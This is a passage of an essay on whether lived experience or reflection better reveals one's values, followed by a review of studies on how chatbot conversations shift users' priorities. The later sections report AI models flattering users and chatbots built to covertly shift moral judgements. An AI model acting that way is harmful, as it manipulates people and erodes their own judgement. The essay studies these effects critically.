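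After her term in the school, the lawyer could wait until the summer to see whether she still misses it, and spend a fortnight in a second school before deciding. She should also ask how the head teacher chose her class. If it was the easiest in the school, she should teach a harder one before she resigns from the firm.

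## Which method to trust when they disagree

Suppose the lawyer has taught in both schools and still misses the pupils in the summer. She then goes through her imagined cases again and concludes that she would do more good by staying in law. She can't find a mistake in either result, so she has to decide whether to believe her experience, which favours teaching, or her reflection, which favours law.

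She has no independent way to check which method is right. If two kitchen scales disagreed, she could test each with a one-kilogram bag of sugar. To test her methods the same way, she would need a value she already knew was hers, and she could know that only through experience, reflection or a mix of the two. Each method also does well by its own standard. If she goes by how her days feel, her reflection looks like a theory that ignores her life, and if she goes by reasons, her happy term shows what she enjoys, which may not be what matters.

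She could judge both methods by a further standard, but she would have to defend that standard too, and then whatever she used to defend it. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and Carlsmith's worry about choosing an idealizing process is a version of it. In practice, she can start with standards that supporters of either method would take seriously, and ask when each standard misleads.

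### Four possible standards

One standard is whether the lawyer will be glad of her decision later, when she knows things about it that she didn't know at the start. But she might be glad in ten years whichever job she took, because each would give her friends, skills and practice in explaining why she was right. Both methods would then pass, although they gave opposite answers. A good method can also fail this test. If her school closes after a year and she can't find another post, she may regret leaving the law even though she chose as well as anyone could have.

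The method whose answers last longer may not be the one to trust, since an answer can last because it is never tested. Suppose a woman has been certain since she was fifteen that she hates dancing, and so refuses every invitation. At forty she is still certain, but she has no idea whether it is still true.

Agreement between independent methods is a better test. If experience and reflection go wrong for different reasons, they will rarely go wrong together. But they may share a source of error. A man from a family of doctors might enjoy medical school partly because his parents are proud of him, and judge what makes a life worthwhile by principles they taught him. His experience and reflection both favor medicine, but if he had grown up in a family of soldiers, both might have favored the army. This test also can't help the lawyer while her experience and reflection disagree, unless she finds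 a third source, such as a friend who has watched her do both jobs.

Finally, she could trust whichever method better predicts what she does. If someone says he values friendship but never rings anybody, we have some reason to doubt him. But a man might drink every evening and miss his daughter's bedtime. The conclusion that he values drink more than his daughter would predict his evenings very well. Yet he would say, with shame, that he values his daughter more, and his shame is evidence that he is right.

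The lawyer can also test her methods on questions whose answers she can check. Before spending a week in a school, she could predict how boring she will find marking, lessons and meetings, and then compare her predictions with her ratings on the day. If she is two points out every time, she should put less trust in any reflection that depends on imagining the job. If she is accurate, she will know that she can predict boredom, but she still won't know how much boredom should count against being useful.

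### Kornblith's doubts about reflection

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith thinks reflection gets too much credit. Many people would side with it because it lets them check everything else, including their experience. He argues that if our beliefs need checking because we make mistakes, our reflection needs checking for the same reason, and the checking never ends.

Kornblith also relies on a psychology study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, according to a review of his essay collection *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and were more than three times as likely to pick the pair on the far right as the one on the far left. Most said they chose their pair for its look or texture. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

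Kornblith concludes that people who examine their reasons usually start by assuming that they are rational, then look for an explanation that fits, which leaves them more confident but no more accurate. He thinks self-examination does little for people who already think well and is likely to make things worse for people who deceive themselves.

He extends the argument to careful reasoning. When a doctor deliberately works through a difficult case, a bias may affect how much weight she gives each symptom, and some diagnoses may never occur to her. Her reasoning seems transparent to her, but she can't detect either problem by introspection.

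One reply is that the stockings study proves less than it seems to. The reviewer notes that other researchers have not always found a preference for the item on the right. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that the preference came from the order in which shoppers examined the stockings. Shoppers remembered the last pair best, so it may really have seemed a little better to them. The reviewer also asks how often reflection has to fail before we should give up on it. Kornblith says that it "frequently" fails, but a failure rate of 1 per cent would trouble only someone who thought reflection was perfect. Kornblith also does not discuss research on the many conditions in which self-consciousness makes people more accurate.

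Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, accepts the psychological evidence for the sake of argument and still rejects the conclusion. A detective might believe, out of prejudice, that the butler committed a murder. If he asks why he believes it, he will invent a respectable reason and keep believing it. But if he asks whether the butler did it and goes through the evidence afresh, he could find that the butler's employer planted some of it. He would then correct his mistake without learning that prejudice caused it.

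Kornblith can answer that a prejudiced detective will also misread the evidence. People remember evidence for their own side better and examine opposing evidence more harshly. Ambardekar grants that this may ruin reflection done alone, but points out that people also reflect together. Someone who disagrees with the detective will raise objections he would not have raised himself, and he will find them harder to ignore. Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith's evidence doesn't count against reflecting with others, not that reflecting with others is reliable overall.

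The detective's question has an answer that doesn't depend on him. So do some of the lawyer's questions, such as what teachers earn and how many tenants a housing lawyer helps in a year. For these she can follow Ambardekar's advice, and she should discuss her conclusions with someone who thinks she is wrong. A friend can also point out that she has compared the best day in teaching with an average day in law. But if they disagree about how much money should matter to her, the friend may simply have different values.

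### The lawyer's choice in numbers

A method that is only fairly reliable may still be worth using. Suppose the lawyer has not yet tried teaching, and staying in law is worth 60 to her. Teaching is worth 100 if it suits her and 20 if it doesn't, and she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it suits her. Without further information, teaching is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52 on average, so she stays in law.

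Now suppose she can try teaching first, and the trial gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not teaching suits her. She will move if the trial goes well and return to law if it doesn't. There are three ways this can end:

- Teaching suits her and the trial goes well: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, worth 100.
- Teaching doesn't suit her but the trial goes well anyway: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, worth 20.
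- The trial goes badly and she stays in law: the remaining 0.56, worth 60.

The average is 32 + 2.4 + 33.6 = 68, a gain of 8 over staying put. The same steps give the value of reflection that is right 65 per cent of the time, and of a trial distorted by adaptation, meaning that she comes to like whatever she is doing. Suppose that adaptation leads half of the people whom teaching doesn't suit to report a good trial:

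| Method | Moves, and teaching suits her | Moves, but it doesn't | Stays in law | Average value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Trial, 80% right | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 68 | 8 |
| Reflection, 65% right | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 62 | 2 |
| Trial with adaptation | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 60.8 | 0.8 |

If she moves, she gains 40 points if teaching suits her and loses 40 if it doesn't. A method therefore helps only if it leads to more good moves than bad ones. Because teaching probably doesn't suit her, a method that is equally accurate in both cases must be right more than 60 per cent of the time to help. Reflection's accuracy barely exceeds that threshold. Adaptation removes nine-tenths of the trial's advantage.

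The model also covers disagreement if we assume that the two methods make their mistakes independently. She should move to teaching if the chance that it suits her is above one half. Suppose her trial goes well but her reflection favours law. If the trial is undistorted, the chance that teaching suits her is 0.112 ÷ 0.19, or about 59 per cent, so she should teach. If adaptation distorts the trial, the chance is 0.112 ÷ 0.307, or about 36 per cent, so she should stay in law.

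In the second case, she should move only if both methods favour teaching. This gains her about 4.1 points, compared with 0.8 for the trial alone and 2 for reflection alone. Reflection helps because it identifies some of the people who have merely got used to the job. It would help much less if the trial had also changed how she reflects.

### What the model hides

The model assumes that teaching is already worth either 100 or 20 to the lawyer before she enters a classroom. A trial can be "right 80 per cent of the time" only if that assumption holds. To measure that percentage, researchers would have to know which people teaching really suited, and they could find out only by using one of the standards above.

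The assumption matters most for adaptation. Without it, 20 per cent of the people whom teaching doesn't suit would report a good trial. With it, half do, so a further 30 per cent have come to like the job. The model counts them as mistaken and values their new life at 20. Suppose instead that they really have changed, and that teaching is now worth 70 to them. They make up 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of all cases, so the average becomes:

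0.32 × 100 + 0.12 × 20 + 0.18 × 70 + 0.38 × 60 = 69.8

The gain from the trial is now 9.8 instead of 0.8, even though people behave the same way and report the same things in both calculations. The only difference is whether we count their new liking for teaching as an error, and measuring their trials more accurately wouldn't settle that. If the lawyer's values are under-defined, there may be no single figure to put in the model.

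### Experiments and written reflection in therapy

Psychotherapy offers some of the few direct comparisons between learning by doing and learning by thinking. Cognitive therapists have two common ways of helping people examine beliefs that make them anxious or depressed.

Suppose a man believes that if he pauses while speaking, everyone will think he is stupid. In a thought record, he writes down the belief, the evidence for and against it, and a more balanced alternative. In a behavioural experiment, he predicts what will happen if he pauses, does it on purpose in a meeting, and checks how people react.

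*Examining the effects of thought records and behavioral experiments* (McManus, Van Doorn and Yiend, 2012) studied how well each method changes beliefs. *Knowing and believing*, which draws on work by McManus and others, reports that behavioural experiments have changed beliefs more than verbal or written methods alone. One suggested explanation is that experience also engages people's emotions. For example, a man can accept in a thought record that nobody minds a pause and still dread the next one.

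Adding experiments to a course of therapy may help less than this suggests, because therapy already includes a lot of discussion. As of 2019, nobody had verified how much the experiments add to the rest of cognitive therapy, according to the protocol for a trial called *Efficacy of Behavioral Experiments in Cognitive Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder*.

Acting and thinking are also hard to separate. Behavioural activation treats depression by focusing on what people do, for instance by planning rewarding activities, while cognitive behavioural therapy works on their thoughts as well. *Cost and outcome of behavioural activation versus cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* describes patients' own accounts of both treatments. Some patients in each group said their thinking had changed, for example that they criticised themselves less, though the cognitive therapy patients mentioned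 such changes more often. So people can change how they think without working on their thoughts directly.

These studies concern beliefs, mostly ones that therapists have good reason to consider false or exaggerated, so a method that weakens them more is better. But we can't assume that a method is better because it changes someone's values more. A term in a school might change what the lawyer cares about more than a weekend of thinking does, but a religious sect that recruited her might change her even more.

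The results do apply to the beliefs behind her choice. She may be convinced she would be helpless in front of thirty teenagers. She could write down the evidence, but would probably learn more from giving one lesson.

### Why people side with their gut

In 1838, Charles Darwin listed reasons for and against marrying. Those in favour included "charms of music and female chit-chat", and one against was having less money for books. Many people find this a strange way to decide about marriage, though they would happily choose a pension this way. *Deciding to be authentic* (Oktar and Lombrozo, 2022) reports five experiments with American adults that investigated why.

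In the first, 654 people read about a choice in one of twelve areas, from romance to investment. In the romance version, you meet Alex and Taylor in a café and feel strongly that Alex is right for you. Later you spend an afternoon with a counsellor listing what matters to you in a partner, and Taylor scores 65 per cent to Alex's 35. In the story, more time would not change either your feeling or your analysis. Since the deliberating was already done, people who preferred Alex were not just saving themselves the effort.

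How much people thought they should rely on intuition varied a good deal between areas. Overall, they said they relied on intuition more than they should and on deliberation less than they should. On a seven-point scale, they rated their actual reliance on intuition at 4.69 and the proper amount at 4.25. For deliberation, the ratings were 4.69 and 5.03.

One explanation is that people consider intuition more accurate about love than about shares. In the third experiment, 631 people therefore read about two women whose feelings and analysis favoured the same option. One acted on her feeling and the other on her analysis. People thought that the woman who followed her feeling had chosen a partner more authentically, but they saw no such difference for investments. They also gave these average ratings, from 1 to 7, for how far a person ought to rely on each way of deciding:

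| Decision | Intuition | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.83 | 4.45 |
| Charitable donations | 4.05 | 5.16 |
| Investment | 3.04 | 5.96 |

The fourth experiment tested whether a concern for authenticity causes the preference. In it, 177 people read about a man called Alex who was making an important but unspecified decision. Half read that he thought it extremely important for the decision to reflect his true self, and half that he thought this not important at all. The first group rated intuition 1.36 points more appropriate on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to say he should follow a recommendation from an expert (by 1.5 points) or an artificial intelligence (by 1.7). Their support for deliberation was slightly lower, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. A fifth experiment with 526 people found the same overall pattern when the researchers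 specified the kind of decision.

People seem to think that some decisions should express who they are, and that their feelings do this better than their calculations. That explains why the lawyer might side with her gut when it conflicts with her list. It doesn't show that her gut is more accurate, because Oktar and Lombrozo measured what people consider appropriate, not how their decisions turned out.

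They also compared deliberation with a quick feeling, which draws on much less experience than a lived trial. A good feeling about a school after an hour's visit is a quick feeling, like the one about Alex in the café. After a term at the school, she would be judging from having marked the essays and sat through the meetings.

When authenticity mattered more in these experiments, people wanted Alex to give more weight to his feelings, but they didn't clearly want him to think less. Similarly, the lawyer can want a decision that feels like her own and still work out whether she can pay the mortgage.

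### Combining experience with reflection

The behavioural experiment combines both methods, because the man in the meeting predicts what will happen before he pauses, then compares the prediction with what happened. In exposure therapy, people also face what they fear, but they don't have to make a prediction first. *Development of a Moderated Online Intervention to Treat Social Anxiety* cites a 2010 review which suggests that experiments may work better for social anxiety than exposure in which people don't test a belief. If so, part of the benefit comes from deciding in advance what the experience will test.

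The lawyer could do the same with her term. She might write down that she expects to enjoy lessons, dread marking and stop caring about her title by half-term. She should also write down what would change her mind. Otherwise she could count a good term as proof that she should teach but blame a bad one on the school.

Falk Lieder, who worked on the study in which people learned from the outcomes of moral dilemmas, is trying to combine the methods more systematically. His group's project, described in UCLA's *Moral Reflection*, builds on that study and on the group's finding that systematic reflection can help people learn more, and faster, from experience. The group wants to find out whether people would also learn more about moral decisions by reflecting on how they made them and what followed. If this works, the group may build a chatbot to guide such reflection.

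The researchers first studied what people overlook. Participants divided money or time between people close to them and distant strangers, then listed the consequences they had considered. Of these, 97 per cent concerned the near future and 66 per cent concerned individuals. Participants averaged about 41 per cent on a scale where 100 per cent is the most altruistic option.

These early results suggest how reflection could add to experience. People can't learn from consequences they don't notice, so a prompt to consider distant people or later years could help. But the researchers also treat the low altruism score as a shortcoming. Someone who thinks that people may favour their own employees or family could see nothing wrong with a score of 41 per cent. A programme that trained people to score higher would assume the answer to a question about values that they might have wanted to think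 through.

Combining methods is also less useful if the lawyer reflects only after the term, because by then she may judge it by standards she picked up while teaching. If, before starting, she wrote down what she cared about, she can at least see what has changed and ask whether she learned something or just got used to the job.

### When to use which

The first consideration is cost. In the model, an undistorted trial gains 6 points more than reflection, so it is the better choice if its cost in lost pay and disruption exceeds that of reflection by less than 6 points. But she can also reflect first and run the trial only if the result is encouraging. Suppose the trial costs 5 points and reflection costs nothing. Going straight to the trial gains 8 points before costs and 3 after. Reflecting first leads to a trial in only 47 per cent of cases, and gains about 6.6 points before costs and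 4.3 after. So when a trial is expensive, it is worth reflecting first, even though reflection is less accurate.

Next comes *reversibility*, because the trial helped only by letting her go back to law if it went badly. If she can't go back, trying teaching is the same as choosing it, which is worth 52. Let *r* be the chance that her firm will take her back, and assume that she otherwise goes on teaching. The average value of the trial is then:

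52 + 16*r*

That is better than staying put only if *r* is above one half, and better than reflection only if *r* is above about 0.63. She should get a written promise from the firm before she leaves.

The model also leaves out *risk to other people*. Suppose a couple fostered a child mainly to find out whether they liked being parents, and sent her back when they didn't. They would have learned something about themselves in a way that harmed the child, and no gain in accuracy would justify that. When a trial could seriously harm someone who hasn't agreed to it, people should rely on reasoning, other people's reports and smaller trials without the same risk.

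The last consideration is whether the question is about *daily experience*. If the lawyer wants to know whether she can stand the noise of a school, she will learn more from a week there than from any argument. But she needs to reason about whether she owes more to her pupils than to tenants she has never met. No particular way of reasoning suits every question, though. Millgram argues in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* that even reflective equilibrium is usable only for a narrow range of purposes.

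Her two results may therefore disagree less than they seemed to. Her terms in the schools were mostly evidence of how she would feel about the work, while her imagined cases were mostly about how much good she would do. Both could be right, in which case she would be happier teaching but would help more people as a lawyer. She would then have to decide how much of her own happiness to give up, and she could not settle that with a more accurate trial.

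## What talking to an AI does to people's values

The lawyer still has to decide how much of her own happiness to give up to help more people. She describes her choice to a chatbot and asks what she should consider. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20 per cent of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice.

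A conversation with an AI could change a person's values, such as how much status or usefulness matters to her. It could also change her opinion on a narrower question, such as whether legal aid does more good than teaching, without changing her values. Or it could lead her to act, for instance by quitting her job. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

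Changes in values also differ in how long they last. A *passing* shift briefly changes a person's priorities but leaves the long-run ordering of her values the same. A *lasting* shift is still there weeks later, when she has stopped thinking about the conversation. Researchers can tell the two apart only by measuring people's values again after a delay.

### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

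Rahman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's priorities without being instructed to. They gave 200 American adults three tasks in a single session. For each task, participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online and wrote at least 30 words of advice. They then read 19 short descriptions of people with different values and rated, from 1 to 6, how similar each person was to them.

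Each of the three dilemmas set someone's own plans against the people close to them. In the first, someone was offered a better-paid job in another city. In the second, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a younger sibling had agreed to rent a home two hours away.

Only the second task involved AI. Three groups of 50 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as thinking partners and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, so that the model could not simply agree with a view the person already held. A fourth group of 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the dilemma and could not reply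 to it.

The main outcome was personal focus, which comes from Schwartz's circle of values:

personal focus = average importance of openness to change and self-enhancement − average importance of conservation and self-transcendence

The researchers took the change in each chat group's score between the first and second tasks, and subtracted the change among the people who only read:

| Model | Extra change in personal focus after the chat | In standard deviations |
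|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | +0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | +0.31 | 0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move someone from the 50th percentile to between the 64th and 70th. Rahman and colleagues point out that earlier experiments that tried to change people's values had effects about as large.

The people who chatted shifted mostly by giving higher ratings to self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Their ratings of self-transcendence, which includes caring about others, hardly changed. If the lawyer responded in the same way, status would matter more to her and usefulness would matter about as much as before.

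By the third task, which nobody did with AI, the difference between the chat groups and the readers had almost disappeared (it ranged from −0.06 to +0.08), so the effect of chatting was temporary. But the chat groups did not necessarily return to where they began. Between the second and third tasks, their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27, while the readers' scores rose by 0.11. The rise in the readers' scores accounts for about a third of the narrowing. Perhaps giving advice on several dilemmas of this kind makes everyone a little more focused on personal interests.

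Participants' impressions of the chatbot did not predict whether it had affected them. They rated it on seven measures, including the quality of its answers, how likeable it was and how much they trusted it. Together, the ratings explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in the shift, an amount that could easily be due to chance. So the lawyer might find the chatbot unimpressive and still come away with different priorities.

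The conversations also affected the advice people wrote, which shared more words and ideas with their own chat than with someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. But the researchers did not score which course of action the advice favoured, so we don't know whether the shift in priorities changed what anyone recommended.

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on their own bias. Earlier research has found that AI models' answers tend to reflect the values of rich Western societies, which put more weight on independence and personal achievement. That would explain why all three models moved people in the same direction. However, the people who chatted also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second task than the readers did, and the extra thinking might have had the same effect. No one in the study discussed a dilemma with another person, either. Ten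 minutes with a friend might have moved people just as far, so we can't tell from the experiment whether AI has a special influence.

### When the decision falls inside the shift

A temporary shift in what the lawyer values probably won't matter if she chats tonight and decides in three weeks, but it might if she writes to her firm while the chat is still open.

Suppose she scores each career from 0 to 10. Law gets 8 for status and 3 for usefulness, and teaching gets 3 for status and 7 for usefulness. Let *w* be the share of the weight she gives to status:

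- Law: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
- Teaching: 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*

The careers tie when *w*, the weight she gives status, is about 0.44. On an ordinary day her weight is 0.42, so teaching scores higher, by 5.32 to 5.10. If the chat raises the weight to 0.47, law scores higher, by 5.35 to 5.12. But if her usual weight were 0.2, the same increase would not change her choice. These figures are invented, since the experiment did not measure weights like these, but they show that a small shift can reverse a close decision. People probably take close decisions to a chatbot more often than easy ones.

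Rahman and colleagues think the shift matters because people often consult a chatbot while they are making up their minds. That is a fair concern about a decision someone makes in one sitting. A change of career usually takes longer, and the lawyer can wait a day or two before she sends anything. Waiting helps less if she talks to the chatbot again every evening, because she might then decide during another shift. The experiment covered only one conversation, so we can't tell from it whether repeated shifts add up or people get used to them.

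A temporary shift can also have lasting effects. If it leads the lawyer to stay at the firm, she will spend years among people who care about status, and may come to care about it more herself.

Her priorities before the chat may still have been wrong. Someone who always puts her family first may need reminding that her own ambitions count too. The shift fades, which is some evidence that she had not discovered anything, but people also forget useful reminders.

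### From advice to action

Luettgau and colleagues ran a trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute that measured what people did after a conversation with an AI. The original version had 2,302 British participants and used only OpenAI's GPT-4o. A version from August 2026 has 6,474 participants and adds Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Most participants chose a problem with their health, career or relationships and discussed it with a model for 20 minutes. A comparison group talked to a model about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the advice and how they were feeling.

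Yamashita (2026) summarised the larger version for the Japanese news site ITmedia in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動*. Between 75 and 79 per cent of people who had discussed a problem said they had acted on the advice. More than 65 per cent said they had followed it even when it was risky enough to affect their lives.

In the hobby group, 55 per cent also said they had followed advice, so people seem to report this readily. The figures come from participants' own accounts, and some of the advice may have been to do things they already intended. A person who asks about her career, for example, may have been about to update her CV anyway. To find out how much the conversation added, the researchers would have needed a comparison group with similar problems who did not discuss them with an AI.

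In the original version, 65 per cent of people who discussed their careers said they had followed the advice, compared with 73 per cent of those who discussed their health. The researchers also varied the models' instructions. When GPT-4o had personal information about participants, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Telling it to be more cautious, or to give more practical advice, made no clear difference to that share.

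Acting on the advice did not make people feel better in any lasting way. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but two to three weeks later the groups no longer differed. People who had followed advice did report feeling better, whether the advice was about a problem or a hobby.

The trial measured actions and well-being, not values, and many participants may have followed advice that already fitted what they cared about. It still matters for values because it suggests that people often act on their conversations with an AI, which makes it easier for a passing shift in their values to have consequences. But the researchers asked about the whole two to three weeks, and someone who acted on the tenth day may have done so long after any shift had faded.

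*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Participants seldom adopted the advice when it was badly justified. This is reassuring if people can recognise a bad justification, but less so if a model can make one sound good.

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. The same paper describes 2026 work by Cheng and colleagues, which found that several models flattered users more than ordinary people did when giving advice. Follow-up experiments found that flattering advice can affect how people feel about their relationships. Those feelings can change without a change in values, but flattery can still make it harder to think about values. If the lawyer says that colleagues who stay at the firm are shallow and the chatbot agrees, she doesn't hear the objection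 a frank friend would raise.

### Handing over the judgement

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the models left the decision to the user, but outside the laboratory, users can ask a chatbot what is right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper.

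They call a value judgement distorted if it is not authentic to the person's own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, which arises when a user hands moral judgements over to the AI. They sorted conversations into four levels:

| Potential for distorted value judgements | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
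| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks the AI to judge, for example whether she is a good person |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |

Helping someone clarify her values is therefore the opposite of distortion on this scale. If the lawyer asked which of her reasons for teaching she would still hold without anyone's admiration, and the chatbot helped her think it through, the conversation would be rated "none". If she asked whether leaving her clients would make her a bad person and accepted the chatbot's verdict, the rating would move towards the other end.

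Severe cases were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, that would still mean 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily. They also measured the potential for distorted beliefs and actions. Counting all three kinds, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of conversations about software.

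When users did leave value judgements to the AI, they usually asked whether they or someone else had behaved badly. The AI often judged the character of a partner or relative it knew only from the user's account, and users seldom objected.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found distorted actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, including cases where people sent messages that the AI had written and then regretted it, some saying "It wasn't me." They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but they could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who has taken on the AI's values is unlikely to complain about them, so finding no cases is only weak evidence that there were none.

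The exact rates are also uncertain because another version of Claude sorted the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. If Claude rated a conversation severe and a person rated it moderate, that would still count as agreement.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users may have liked being agreed with, or they may have wanted someone else to decide. Either way, training a chatbot to win approval could end up encouraging people to let it judge for them.

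Most conversations in Rahman and colleagues' experiment would probably count as "none" or "mild" on Sharma's scale, because the models offered considerations and left the judgement to the user. People's priorities still shifted. The scale picks up users who ask an AI to judge for them, but it can miss the subtler influence of which considerations the AI mentions and how long it spends on each. The low rates in *Who's in Charge?* therefore do not measure how often a conversation changes someone's priorities.

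### Seeing one's values through an AI

An AI can also infer people's values and show them its inferences. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a companion chatbot called Day for a month, sending an average of about 159 messages each. An AI then used these chats to predict how each person would answer Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. In a two-hour interview, participants compared the predictions with their own answers and could read the AI's reasoning.

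The predictions were moderately accurate. A companion paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), reports a correlation of about 0.58 between the predictions and people's own scores. About 64 per cent were within one point of the person's answer on the six-point scale, but random guesses would be that close 44 per cent of the time if people used the whole scale evenly.

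Even so, five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's account of their values to their own survey answers. Sometimes the AI had corrected a fault in those answers. One woman realised that she had misread some questions that the AI had interpreted correctly. Another said that she always chose answers near the middle, which she attributed to the way Koreans tend to answer surveys. In cases like these, the chats may have been better evidence than the questionnaire.

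Other participants changed their view of themselves because they found the AI's reasoning persuasive. Several noticed themselves deferring to it. People readily explain choices they never made, so it isn't surprising that some accept a fluent explanation of their values, especially one that cites their own messages. If the lawyer read that her chats showed a deep need for recognition, she could probably think of examples whether or not it was true.

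The AI also tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Both errors make people look more focused on themselves than they say they are, and the chatbots in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues moved people in the same direction. Someone who accepted the AI's account might therefore come to see herself as more independent than she is.

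The study had no comparison group and only 20 participants, too few to show how common these reactions are. The interviews recorded people's reactions as they happened, so we don't know whether anyone kept the new view of herself.

### Chatbots built to persuade

None of the chatbots discussed so far were instructed to push people towards a particular value, but a company or government could build one that was and hide the fact. Rahman and colleagues review research close to this, in which people wrote with help from an AI model biased towards one side of a debate. Afterwards, their own attitudes leaned the same way. Most were unaware of the influence, and warnings did not weaken it. The same suggestions changed attitudes more when they came from an interactive assistant than when people read them as fixed text.

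This research measured attitudes to particular issues, though, and people can change their opinions without changing their values. Someone who has always cared about the poor may turn against a tax after learning that it falls mainly on them. The results are therefore not directly comparable with the shift in the relative importance of values that Rahman and colleagues found in their experiment.

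Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgements. The effect lasted for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. People rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, so they did not seem to notice its influence. But the experiment tested judgements on particular moral questions, and a person can decide that a certain lie was acceptable while still valuing honesty as much as before.

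These studies tracked people's actions for up to three weeks and their moral judgements for two. None tested whether talking to an AI had changed how people ranked their values weeks later. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to discuss their decisions with a chatbot or think about them alone, and giving everyone the same values questionnaire before the study and several months after it. They would need a large sample, because a small lasting shift would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in people's answers.

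## How an AI can help with either route without choosing the answer

A chatbot can influence the lawyer's decision without recommending a career. If she asks whether to become a teacher, it might give a neutral-sounding reply such as "Let's think it through" or "Try it for a month". Her terms in the schools favoured teaching and her imagined cases favoured the law, so a chatbot that had proposed only one of these methods might have determined her choice.

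An AI steers the *conclusion* if it makes a particular answer more likely, for instance by dwelling on teachers' pay. It steers the *method* if it influences how she looks for an answer. People are less likely to notice this, but it could also affect which answer she reaches. In the earlier model of her choice, which uses invented figures, 47 out of 100 people in her position would move to teaching after reflecting, and 62 would after a trial that led some of them to like whatever they were doing. An AI that sent everyone on such trials would produce 15 more teachers per hundred than one that had everyone reflect, even if it never recommended teaching.

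### Why chatbots lean towards talk

A chatbot can offer conversation more easily than anything else. It can discuss teaching at any hour, but someone else has to provide a classroom where the user can try it. Unless its designers plan for such trials, it will probably answer a question about values with more conversation.

It may also favour one kind of conversation. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) compared two assistants that asked questions and gave no advice. The 128 participants faced a big decision, such as quitting a job or having a child. They wrote down their thoughts alone until they had nothing to add, then chatted for at least ten turns. Both assistants used the same language model and were meant to help people combine "head, heart, and gut". The plain version only had instructions to do this, while Reflecti-Mate also kept count of what each person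 had talked about and asked about whatever they had neglected.

With the plain version, people used more reasoning language, such as words about causes, whether they had started out reserved, emotional or intuitive. With Reflecti-Mate, they used the three kinds of language about equally. Among Reflecti-Mate's users, 72 per cent agreed that the questions had helped them to integrate head, heart and gut, compared with 44 per cent of those who used the plain version.

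Word counts are a crude measure, though. One of Reflecti-Mate's scripted questions asks what emotions come up, which is bound to produce emotional words. The researchers also counted past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, and any question about the past will produce those. Still, the study suggests that telling a model to be balanced is not enough to make it balanced. Even Reflecti-Mate's scripted questions covered only experiences that people had already had or heard about, and none suggested seeking a new one.

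### Can an adviser be neutral?

Lukas Gloor's imagined adviser, the superintelligent AI in the house by the lake, helps to set up experiments as well as answering questions, so it doesn't have this bias towards talk. A person could use virtual reality to find out what it is like to be born into a poorer family, or have a copy of herself do so and read the copy's report. She decides what to ask, which experiments to run and when to stop.

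In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor describes this adviser as neutral about values only as far as possible. Nobody can do philosophy without some method, so the adviser must already favour some methods over others. Arbitrary features of its reasoning will also affect its wording. Gloor also worries that an AI might wrongly believe it knows a person's values better than she does, and advise her accordingly.

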